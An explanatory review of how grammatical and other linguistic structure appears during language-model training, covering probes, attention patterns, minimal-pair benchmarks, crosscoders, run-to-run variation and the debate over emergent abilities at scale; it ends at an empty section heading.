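# How linguistic structure appears during the training of language models, and what it shows about the emergence of abilities

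## How learning is measured while a language model trains

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, using a procedure that adjusts the network after each batch of predictions, and give it no dictionary or rules of grammar. A trained model can nonetheless tell nouns from verbs, and it usually assigns a higher probability to a sentence with the right verb ending than to the same sentence with the wrong one. Researchers who study training dynamics ask when this knowledge forms, in what order, and whether it forms gradually or within a short stretch of training. Grammar is useful for studying these questions because linguists have already described much of what a speaker of English must master, so researchers know what to look for before training begins. The answers bear on a wider dispute about whether new abilities in AI appear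 suddenly and whether anyone can predict them.

### Prediction and loss

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The cats" from the sentence "The cats annoy Tim", a model trained on next-token prediction assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2 and the models behind today's chatbots work this way. A masked language model such as Google's BERT receives the whole sentence with a word blanked out, "The cats ___ Tim", and predicts the missing word using the words on both sides. BERT's training blanks out about 15% of the tokens.

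Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. If the correct token is "annoy" and the model gives it a probability of 2%, the loss on that token is 3.9 (using natural logarithms); at 20% it is 1.6, and at 100% it is zero. Trott explains in *How a model got its weights* that the average combines many things that a model may learn at different times. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on subject-verb agreement, and that the loss on those tokens falls by 1.0 within a few hundred steps. This lowers the overall loss by only 0.01, which is too little to notice on a chart, so researchers need more specific measures to see a model learning grammar.

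At each training step, the network processes a batch of text, and an algorithm changes the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, to lower the loss. Step counts from different projects are not directly comparable because batch sizes differ. One step of Pythia, a family of research models, covers about 2.1 million tokens, while one step in the standard reproductions of BERT covers about 131,000. Pythia has therefore processed about as much text by step 1,000 as the BERT reproductions have by step 16,000.

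### Checkpoints and seeds

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Companies rarely release checkpoints, and without them researchers can study only the finished model. In an interview in Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra called this lack of access one of the biggest hurdles in the field. She added that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

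A second run matters because training involves chance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, including the initial weights and usually the order of the data. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT 25 times with different seeds to separate facts about one network from facts about the training procedure. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order, so that researchers can compare sizes while holding the data fixed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine new seeds at each of five small Pythia sizes.

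| Suite | Training task | Model sizes | Runs | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | masked word | one (BERT-Base) | 25 | 28, for five runs only: every 20,000 steps to step 200,000, then every 100,000 |
| Pythia | next token | 70 million to 12 billion parameters | one per size on each of two versions of the data | 154: step 0, then 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 |
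| PolyPythias | next token | 14 to 410 million parameters | 10 per size, counting the original | 154, on the Pythia schedule |

The PolyPythias runs give a sense of how much the random seed affects a model. Average accuracy varied little between seeds, and only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in their loss. The runs agreed far less on individual questions. Their agreement on multiple-choice answers settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical answers, so two runs can earn the same score while getting different questions right. The suite stops at 410 million parameters, and the larger Pythia models have no such set of seeds to show whether a jump seen in one run would recur in another.

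### Three ways to look for grammar

**Probes.** When a model processes the word "cats", each layer of the network turns the word into a list of numbers, called its internal state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover a property from that state, such as whether the noun is singular or plural. The simplest probe multiplies the state h by a learned matrix W, adds a constant b and uses a function g to convert the result into a guess: ŷ = g(Wh + b). If the guesses are right on words the probe has not seen, the state contains the information. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in these models, counts 147 studies that used probing.

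A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives one reason: a state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes scored well above chance even on a property that the experimenters had scattered through the data as random noise. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a cleaner case, because bracket matching has a known solution. Probes of the network recovered the nesting depth, a distance, and which open bracket had to close next. Erasing the first two from the internal state barely affected performance, but blocking the attention link that carried the third made performance collapse.

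A probe may also learn the structure itself instead of detecting what the model has learned. *Emergent Structures and Training Dynamics in Large Language Models*, a survey by Teehan, Clinciu and colleagues (2022), describes an experiment in which probes did surprisingly well on a network that had never been trained, as long as they had plenty of labelled examples. Researchers therefore compare each probe with a control, such as the same probe on random labels or on the untrained network. Even with good controls, a probe's accuracy may have little to do with the model's behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), results from syntax probes did not explain how well models did on tests of grammatical judgment.

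**Attention patterns.** BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads. When the network processes a word, each head assigns weights to the other words and draws more information from those with higher weights. The smallest model in the original Pythia suite has 48 heads and the largest has 1,440. Some heads come to specialise in one grammatical relation, a tendency called syntactic attention structure.

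In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) measured how well a model's attention heads match dependency grammar, in which every word except the root of the sentence has one parent. In "The cats annoy Tim", the parent of "The" is "cats", and the parent of both "cats" and "Tim" is "annoy". For each type of relation, they chose the head whose strongest attention link most often ran between a word and its parent. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parent these heads identify. If the heads identify the parent of two of the three non-root words in the example, the score is 67%.

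The network itself computes attention weights, whereas a probe adds its own classifier. But a large attention weight doesn't guarantee that later computation uses the information. Saphra warns that a structure may be vestigial, meaning that it formed early in training and is no longer useful. Researchers usually check this by ablation, which means disabling the head and seeing what the model does worse. Trott describes such a test on heads that seemed to help models distinguish the senses of words like "lamb". Disabling them lowered performance but did not eliminate it, and in larger models other heads partly compensated.

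**Minimal pairs.** The third method uses only the model's output probabilities. Researchers test whether the model assigns a higher probability to "The cats annoy Tim" than to "The cats annoys Tim". The two sentences have the same length and nearly the same words, so a difference in probability should come from the grammar. With a masked model, researchers score each sentence by masking one token at a time and adding up the log probabilities of the original tokens.

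This pair comes from the standard collection, *BLiMP*. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated its 67 sets of 1,000 pairs from templates written by linguists, covering twelve areas of English grammar. The majority vote of human judges matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individual judges matched it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5%. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%. It can get some pairs right because a word pair like "cats annoy" is more likely than "cats annoys", so a score somewhat above the 50% expected from guessing is weak evidence of grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for the repetitive structures and implausible sentences its templates produce.

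BLiMP accuracy counts each sentence pair as right or wrong, so a tiny shift in probability can flip the result for a pair. A continuous metric such as p/(p + q), where p is the probability of the grammatical sentence and q is the probability of the ungrammatical one, avoids this because it changes gradually between 0 and 1.

When a model appears to have learned something can depend on how learning is measured. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares a probe with the model's own answers on subject-verb agreement in Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. By step 512, the probe was nearly perfect, but the model's answers were still at chance. The model's internal states already separated singular from plural subjects, but along a direction that the readout, the final layer that turns those states into token probabilities, did not yet use to choose between the two verb forms. In 31-million-parameter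 models, raising only the readout's learning rate made the readout develop earlier and narrowed the gap, while the final losses stayed within 0.06 of one another. The gap is largest early in training, when many reported jumps also occur.

### What "emergence" means

Writers on language models use "emergence" in three senses. In the oldest, a property is emergent if it arises from the interactions of a system's parts and nobody built it in. All the grammar in a language model is emergent in this sense, however slowly it forms. The second sense is a jump over training time, when a score stays flat and then climbs steeply over a small share of the steps in a single run. The third is a jump across scale, when researchers compare finished models of increasing size or training compute and find an ability in the large ones that they had no reason to expect from the small ones. The 2022 paper that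 made the term "emergent abilities" famous uses it in this third sense.

Jumps in ability during training are often confused with jumps across model sizes, but neither implies the other. Chen and colleagues, whose jumps occur within single runs, say they use "breakthroughs", "phase transitions", "breaks" and "emergence" interchangeably, and cite earlier work on both kinds of jump as precedent. If eight models of different sizes all master agreement abruptly at step 2,000 and then train to step 143,000, every run contains a jump, but the finished models all pass the test, so a chart of score against size is flat. Conversely, if small models never get beyond guessing while large ones improve gradually throughout training, the chart may show a sharp rise with size even though no run contained a jump. When larger models also train on more text, moving up in size resembles moving further along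 a run. Even then, using evidence about one kind of jump to support claims about the other requires a separate argument.

### Locating a jump

To say when a jump happened, researchers need a rule. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which a curve bends upward most sharply. If f(t) is the score at step t and d is a chosen distance, then

break(f, d) = the t that maximises [f(t+d) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−d)].

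The first bracket is the gain just after t and the second the gain just before it. Here are five invented checkpoints with d = 5,000:

| Step | BLiMP accuracy (%) | Gain before | Gain after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 52 | | | |
| 10,000 | 53 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 15,000 | 55 | 2 | 12 | **10** |
| 20,000 | 67 | 12 | 4 | −8 |
| 25,000 | 71 | | | |

The break is at step 15,000, where the steep climb begins. Loss falls as the model improves, so one must flip its sign before applying the formula. The formula returns a break for any curve. On a straight line, every difference is zero, so a little noise determines which step the formula picks. A reported break is therefore meaningful only if the difference is large and runs with other seeds have a break at about the same step.

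### How gradual change can look sudden

If only the first and last checkpoints in the table had been saved, we would see a rise from 52% to 71% but not know whether the model gained those 19 points steadily or mostly in one burst. Joining the two points with a straight line would not help, because the line has no bend to show when a burst happened. Widely spaced checkpoints can thus make a gradual rise look sudden, or hide a sudden one. The public MultiBERTs checkpoints begin at step 20,000, and Chen and colleagues found that the sharp rise in UAS was already over by then, so they had to train their own models to see it. Their BERT model seemed to get better at using contexts of every length at the same time, but they caution that the improvements may have come one after another between two saved checkpoints.

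The time axis can also mislead. Many training charts use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal distance multiplies the number of steps by ten. Suppose a score rises at a constant rate from 50% at the start to 100% at step 100,000. It is 50.05% at step 100, 50.5% at step 1,000 and 55% at step 10,000, so on a logarithmic axis the curve looks flat across most of the chart and then rises sharply at the right-hand edge. Mind Matters (2023) makes the same point about charts of accuracy against model size. A logarithmic axis can also make a burst of early learning look gradual. The first 1,000 steps of a Pythia run are 0.7% of its training, but they fill more than half of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1.

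Plotting learning against the step count can also mislead, because the training algorithm may change the weights more at some steps than at others. Chen and colleagues tested for this by redrawing their curves against the overall size of the weights, the distance of the weights from their starting values, and the approximate length of the path the weights had taken. The jumps remained on all three axes, so a burst of larger weight changes is unlikely to have produced them.

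### The call to study the changing network

In a May 2022 survey of the field, Teehan and colleagues found many studies of what linguistic information models contain, but few of how a network's internal organisation changes as it learns. They highlighted functional units, which are parts of a network that group related functions together. Researchers had found such units in image-recognition networks, where separate branches specialise in different kinds of feature, but Teehan and colleagues found little comparable work on language models. They called for research that traces linguistic abilities to structures forming in the network during training. They also noted disagreement over what it means for a model to "encode" syntax.

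The survey predates both Pythia and PolyPythias, so researchers had little material for such research at the time. They have much more now, though research practice has changed more slowly. Four years after the survey, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) renewed the call in *Position*, arguing that a finished model is a snapshot of a process and that a science of AI has to explain the process. They observe that most studies of the circuits inside language models still examine a single model, and often a single checkpoint.

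## The order in which language models acquire linguistic structure

As language models train, their predictions first reflect word frequencies, then common word pairs, then longer phrases. Masked models learn much of grammar before they can reliably recall facts or reason. The order is similar across runs, model sizes and even types of network, and any explanation of why some abilities appear suddenly also has to account for this regularity.

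### Early studies

A few researchers had already studied how models change during training before Teehan and colleagues called for more such work. Saphra and Lopez (2019) studied a recurrent network, the main type of neural language model before transformers, and found that it learned parts of speech earlier than the topic of a text. Chiang and colleagues (2020) and Liu and colleagues (2021) studied masked models related to BERT and found that they learned syntactic rules early, but learned world knowledge and reasoning later and less stably. Choshen and colleagues (2022) compared models with different architectures, initial weights and data orders, and found that they all learned grammatical generalisations in similar stages.

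A common estimate is that masked models learn syntactic rules within about the first 20% of training. That percentage depends heavily on the length of the run. The MultiBERTs trained for two million steps, so 20% of a run is 400,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found that Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model is correct on over 90% of subject-verb agreement pairs after about 4 billion tokens, which is little more than 1% of its run.

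A fixed order also does not show that one ability depends on another. Evanson and colleagues (2023) found that models acquire syntactic abilities in a similar order, but most of these abilities improve in parallel from the start of training. If models improve at both agreement and question formation from step 1, but faster at agreement, they will all reach 80% on agreement first, even if neither ability depends on the other.

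### From word frequencies to phrases

An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of these sequences in a body of text. A unigram model ignores context and predicts each word according to its overall frequency. A bigram model uses only the previous word, so after "cats" it gives the highest probability to the word that most often follows "cats". A 5-gram model uses the previous four words. Although neural language models store no table of counts, their predictions early in training resemble those of n-gram models, with n increasing as training continues.

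Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed this progression in five training runs of a 124-million-parameter model built like GPT-2. Each run lasted a million steps of about 33,000 tokens each. They saved 222 checkpoints per run, 100 steps apart at first and 25,000 apart by the end, and used each checkpoint to continue short passages of text. At step 0 the output was random ("gush liqueur Defense trophies"). At step 100, 99.8% of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 a model could produce "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

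The models' probabilities on unseen text changed in the same way. Their similarity to a unigram model's probabilities peaked at around step 1,000, and their similarity to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found the same n-gram sequence in 1,418 checkpoints, tested on over 110,000 tokens of English. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on one of two datasets. Some were Mamba and RWKV networks, which lack a transformer's attention heads. When Michaelov and colleagues trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards. The n-gram sequence therefore does not depend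 on attention heads. These runs lasted only 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, so the evidence for Mamba and RWKV covers only early training.

### What the 98% figure means

Michaelov and colleagues also asked how much of a model's behaviour a few simple quantities could explain. They fitted an equation of this form at each checkpoint:

log p(word) ≈ a + b₁ · log(word frequency) + b₂ · log(5-gram probability) + b₃ · (similarity to context)

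The last quantity compares the word's meaning with the average meaning of the words before it, using a separate set of word vectors. The equation explained up to 98% of the variance in the log probabilities a model gave to different words.

That figure is a peak, which ranges from 86% to 98% depending on the model. Models reach it early in training, when their predictions follow word frequency most closely and they have barely begun to use context. The fit then falls sharply as they rely less on word frequency. It levels off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and falls furthest in the largest models, though never below 50%.

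Even if frequency explained 98% of the variance in a model's log probabilities late in training, the model could still have learned a lot of grammar, because grammar accounts for little of that variance. Suppose the log probabilities have a standard deviation of 3, and so a variance of 9. If learning agreement raises the log probability of one token in a hundred by 1.0, it adds about 0.01 to the variance, or roughly 0.1% of the total. Minimal pairs can detect this knowledge because they cancel out most of the variation due to frequency.

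The explained part also includes some grammar. People mostly write grammatical sentences, so counts of five-word sequences reflect many local rules. This is why the 5-gram model in the BLiMP study did better than guessing, though much worse than GPT-2. The equation cannot measure how much of the gap between those two models a given checkpoint has closed.

### Why simple patterns come first

Language models tend to learn simple relations between words before complex ones, which researchers call "simplicity bias". One plausible cause is that the training text contains more examples of each simple pattern. Every token in the text provides evidence about word frequencies. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion different pairs, so a typical pair has far fewer examples than a typical single token, and a typical longer sequence has fewer still.

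Frequency predicts much of the order in which models learn individual tokens. Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on a million tokens, each in its own context, and counted a token as acquired when its smoothed loss had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest point. A token's frequency in the training text explained 76% of the variance in the logarithm of the step at which it was acquired. Adding five more properties, including context length and part of speech, raised this to only 78%. Because simple patterns also tend to be common, it is hard to tell from observing training alone whether a network learns them early because they are simple or because they are common.

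This measure of timing can misleadingly make some rare continuations seem to be among the first things a model learns, because their loss is lowest during the first 1,000 steps. Chang and colleagues examined 122 such cases, and in 96% of them the model never improved on random guessing by more than 5%. It briefly did slightly better on the token and then got worse.

The loss on an individual token often drops or rises suddenly, even while the overall loss falls smoothly. These changes recur across runs. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Each run used a different data order, so no particular batch of text can have caused the shared changes. Chang and colleagues infer that some learning becomes possible only once the model has reached a certain state.

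The inference is reasonable, but it does not identify which earlier skill made the later one possible. The runs also shared a learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Evanson and colleagues saw broad grammatical abilities improve in parallel, which suggests that these abilities may not depend on one another in this way, even if some finer skills do.

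The BERT model in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* may be an exception to the simple-to-complex order, because it seemed to improve with contexts of every length at the same time.

### How runs converge and diverge

A shared order does not mean that two runs make the same predictions at every stage. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five PolyPythias seeds at each of the suite's five sizes. They measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

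KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · log[p(s)/q(s)]

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two runs give to token s, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the runs agree exactly. If one run gives "annoy" and "like" 50% each and another gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51. Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, agreement between runs went through four phases:

| Steps | Agreement between runs | Predictions |
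|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | almost constant | all tokens about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | approach word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | begin to use context |
| 2,000 onwards | rises slowly in larger models, roughly flat in the smallest | become more stable, at least in larger models |

The loss falls throughout training, even while the runs diverge. This is possible because runs that all predict word frequencies are wrong in the same way. When they begin to use context, each run corrects different mistakes first, so they all get closer to real text while becoming less like one another. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they began. The larger ones converge again faster, though the largest here has only 410 million parameters. The reconvergence begins at about the same time as models form induction heads, which are attention heads that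 help them copy earlier patterns in a text.

The runs' predictions are most similar for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of". They are less similar for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare tokens they differ more at the end of training than at the start. Frequency probably explains much of the difference between word types, but Fehlauer and colleagues still found closer agreement on function words after accounting for it. After a similar adjustment, however, Chang and colleagues found that function words tended to have unstable learning curves.

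Chang and colleagues' five runs also grew more alike, then less, then more again, but the changes were much smaller, with correlations above 0.95 after step 1,000. Correlation can stay high when two models rank tokens similarly but differ in confidence, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence is sensitive to that difference.

On the grammar benchmark BLiMP, Fehlauer and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they compared how strongly each run preferred the grammatical sentence in each pair. Runs can thus follow a similar overall course but temporarily differ on particular sentences, so chance could affect which grammatical rule a run adopts.

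The phase boundaries are approximate because the checkpoints in this analysis double in step number, so the nearest ones to step 2,000 are at 1,000 and 4,000. Only the divergence and reconvergence were visible in the MultiBERTs, whose public checkpoints start too late to show the first two phases. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the fastest changes in Pythia occur during warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising to its full value, and that this may affect the phases.

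### Tracking features with crosscoders

Output probabilities can show that a model has changed, but not what has changed inside it. One way to look inside is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of features. Each feature is a direction in the internal state, and only a few of the many thousands are active on any one word. One might be active on plural nouns and another on prepositions. But autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints learn separate lists of features, and there is no reliable way to match them.

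A crosscoder solves this by learning one list for several checkpoints together. If x_c is the internal state for a word at checkpoint c, then

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

The encoder matrices E_c combine the states from all checkpoints into one set of feature strengths f, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder matrices D_c reconstruct each checkpoint's state from these strengths. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises the use of many features. If a feature is absent from a checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its column in that checkpoint's decoder towards zero. Plotting the column's length across checkpoints therefore gives a growth curve for the feature.

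In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) drew such curves for the middle layers of the 160-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models. Some features exist in the random network before training, weaken suddenly at around step 128, recover, and then fade. Most of the others begin to form at around step 1,000 and then persist through more than 60% of the checkpoints. For most features, the direction before step 1,000 is almost unrelated to the direction afterwards. Ge and colleagues describe the change around step 1,000 as a move from learning statistics to learning features.

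The later features appeared in a rough order of complexity. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features involved in copying, and features sensitive to wider context, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity explained about a tenth of the variance in when features peaked.

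Some features formed abruptly and others gradually. It is hard to say how abruptly, because the study used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints. It had none between steps 512 and 1,000, just before the main turning point, and the gaps grew to about 14,000 steps late in training. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports clear thresholds in training time and model size for features that represent particular concepts.

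Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders to study which features a model relies on for agreement at different points in training. They estimated how much setting a feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, then divided the effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the effects at all the checkpoints compared. In Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, a feature for prepositions scored 0.00 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.99 at 286 billion, so nearly all of its influence came at the last checkpoint. A feature for the noun "woman" scored 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at the same checkpoints.

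The early model relied mainly on features for particular tokens, such as the ending "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion tokens of training, it had features for broader groups, such as plural nouns for people, and by the end it had features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. Accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (about steps 64 to 2,000) and then levelled off. The features continued to change after that, so the way a model produces its answers can change even when its accuracy does not.

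After 6 billion tokens of training, many of the features that the multilingual model BLOOM used for grammatical agreement responded to only one language. By 341 billion tokens, languages such as English, French and Spanish shared many more of these features, although accuracy had barely changed since 55 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and much of Hindi's overlap with the other languages came from features for punctuation.

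These comparisons give only a coarse picture of the order. Each main analysis covers three checkpoints, which Bayazit and colleagues chose because accuracy or internal states had shifted around them. For Pythia, none of the three falls between 4 and 286 billion tokens, a span that makes up almost 99% of the training run. People also labelled the features by reading the text that activated them, and early features were often hard to interpret. Some of the apparent move towards abstract grammar could therefore be due to late features being easier to label.

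### The speed of learning in the 2026 studies

Three studies from 2026 looked at how quickly models learn different kinds of linguistic information. In June, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, apart. The probes had to tell apart sentences that differed in one of four ways:

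| Difference | Example | Accuracy from word counts alone | First checkpoint at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" / "terrible" | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | lied "to protect" / "to humiliate" | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | "the finished report" / "finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

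Reblitz-Richardson describes the rise as step-like for single words and gradual for syntax and combined meaning. The proposed reason is that a model can learn the moral tone of "betrayed" from the words that tend to appear near it, whereas syntax requires the model to relate several words to each other.

The reported accuracies rise less abruptly for single words. The probe for morally loaded words scored 59% on the untrained network, between 73% and 76% at step 1,000, and 94% at step 4,000. The rise was fast, but it took more than one interval between checkpoints.

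The order of the four results also exactly matches the third column of the table, with the probe learning sooner the distinctions that are easier to make from word counts alone. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the order alone cannot show whether the type of knowledge or the difficulty of the dataset is responsible. In a stricter test of combined meaning, the probe was trained on three kinds of sentence and tested on a fourth with almost none of the same contrasting words. Accuracy passed 70% by step 3,000, earlier than in the table, and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. This is good evidence that the model combines the meanings of words, and it also shows how much the apparent timing of an ability depends on the test.

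The late date for syntax is even less certain. The probe receives an average of the internal states of a sentence's words, which may blur word order. OLMo-2 had processed about 12.6 billion tokens by step 6,000, whereas a Pythia model of similar size was already over 90% correct on agreement after 4 billion. The models and tests differ, but this gap is a reason not to treat the probe's date as the moment when syntax appears. The gradual rise in the probe's results is also compatible with the abrupt formation of syntactic attention in BERT, since an attention head can specialise quickly while the information a probe can detect builds up slowly.

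In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (January 2026), Chen, Miller and colleagues reported a much later jump. They took pairs of sentences related by a grammatical transformation, such as an active sentence and its passive version, and measured the distance between their average internal states in Pythia's 410-million-parameter model. The distance grew over training and rose sharply around step 64,000, which they interpret as a likely phase transition. The neighbouring checkpoints they list are at steps 32,000 and 96,000, so the rise could have taken up to 64,000 steps, or 45% of the run.

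The measure is also a problem because the distance between two states grows if all the model's states get larger. Reblitz-Richardson had a similar problem when measuring how much random noise a probe could tolerate. That tolerance fell from 18.3 to 4.7 between steps 4,000 and 36,000, but was nearly flat once the noise was scaled to the size of the internal states. Without such a correction, the jump at step 64,000 is weak evidence of new grammatical knowledge. It also does not show when models learn grammar in general, since a larger Pythia model mastered agreement by about step 2,000.

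The May study, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026), examined semantic roles, or who did what to whom. Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters outside the word embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token). They then froze everything except the embeddings and trained each model to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by picking out words from a sentence. The models scored 36% to 45% for overlap with the correct answers, against 24% to 26% for networks whose frozen parameters were random.

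Part of this gap came from the word embeddings, which could still adapt to the task. When Griffiths and Musolesi froze nearly all of the embeddings too, the advantage over a random network shrank to 2.7 and 3.6 percentage points in the two largest models and was no longer detectable in the two smallest. Separate probes of individual layers still detected some information about semantic roles in models of every size.

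Those layer probes also provide the study's evidence about timing. Scores levelled off within the first 10 to 20 epochs, the study's fixed units of training, but the probes ran only every fifth epoch, so they could not show whether scores rose suddenly within the first few. Five epochs amount to about 0.5 billion tokens for the smallest model and 3.8 billion for the largest, nearly as much text as Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model needed to master agreement. The best layer's score at the end of training rose steadily across the four model sizes, from 17% in the smallest to 31% in the largest.

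## The view that abilities appear at a threshold of scale

According to the threshold view, a model must reach a certain scale before it can acquire some abilities. This view concerns finished models of different sizes, whereas the studies described so far mostly followed models through training.

### The 2022 definition

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance stays close to random guessing up to a critical scale, then rises well above chance. They measure scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

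Three-digit addition is a well-known example. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Another example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. DeepMind's Gopher models did no better than guessing at sizes up to 7.1 billion parameters, but the 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20% above chance.

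The best case for the view may be Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that this was because the model processes text in only one direction, and they proposed training one that uses both. Google's PaLM, which also processes text in one direction, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters. In the blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei concluded more generally that "scaling further would unlock even more emergent abilities".

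These comparisons locate a threshold only roughly. There was no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, a 39-fold gap, and no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion. As with widely spaced checkpoints, steady improvement across either gap could look like a jump.

Most tasks did not show the pattern. Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a collection contributed by many researchers, by how scores changed with scale. By their lists, 67 tasks were emergent, 58 improved smoothly, 45 were too hard for every model, and 40 fitted none of these groups. Among the grammar tasks, subject-verb agreement and a test with nonsense words improved smoothly, but the ability to order adjectives was emergent and appeared only with a PaLM model.

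### Breakthroughness and linearity

BIG-Bench has two measures of how a score changes with model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas. List the scores from the smallest model to the largest, and let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to the smaller of the two models. Then

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared differences between neighbouring scores)

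breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared differences between neighbouring scores)

One large jump raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median, so it lowers linearity and raises breakthroughness. The first three rows below use invented scores:

| Case | Scores of five models (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Late jump | 0, 2, 4, 6, 80 | 2.2 | 40.0 |
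| Small late gain | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 3 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| Galactica on checkmate-in-one | 0.54, 0.43, 1.77, 1.29, 3.03 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The third row shows a weakness of the breakthroughness measure. A model that fails 97% of the time can get a high breakthroughness score if the smaller models all scored close to zero on the task. Both measures also ignore how far apart the models are in size.

### Checkmate in one move

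The last row of the table comes from a BIG-Bench task that gives a model the moves of a chess game and asks for a move that delivers checkmate. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) says the task tests keeping track of the board, knowing the rules, and connecting moves that are far apart in the text. In the usual account, models get steadily better at producing valid moves as they grow, and the ability to find checkmate appears only later.

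The first half of this account has better support than the second. Wei and colleagues list a separate test of tracking the chessboard among the tasks that improved smoothly, but list checkmate-in-one among those on which no model beat chance. *Galactica* (2022) reports the scores in the table for models with 125 million to 120 billion parameters, whose training text included over 19,000 chess games. The top score of 3.03% was the best of any large language model at the time, and the increase across the models was small and uneven.

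*The Weight of Silence* (2026) found the same separation between legal and good moves, but across training methods instead of model sizes. The share of legal moves rose from 38% in a model trained only by imitation to 61% in one also trained with reinforcement learning. The share of moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, stayed at 9–10%. A component skill can therefore improve a lot without any gain on the full task.

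### Why a threshold might exist

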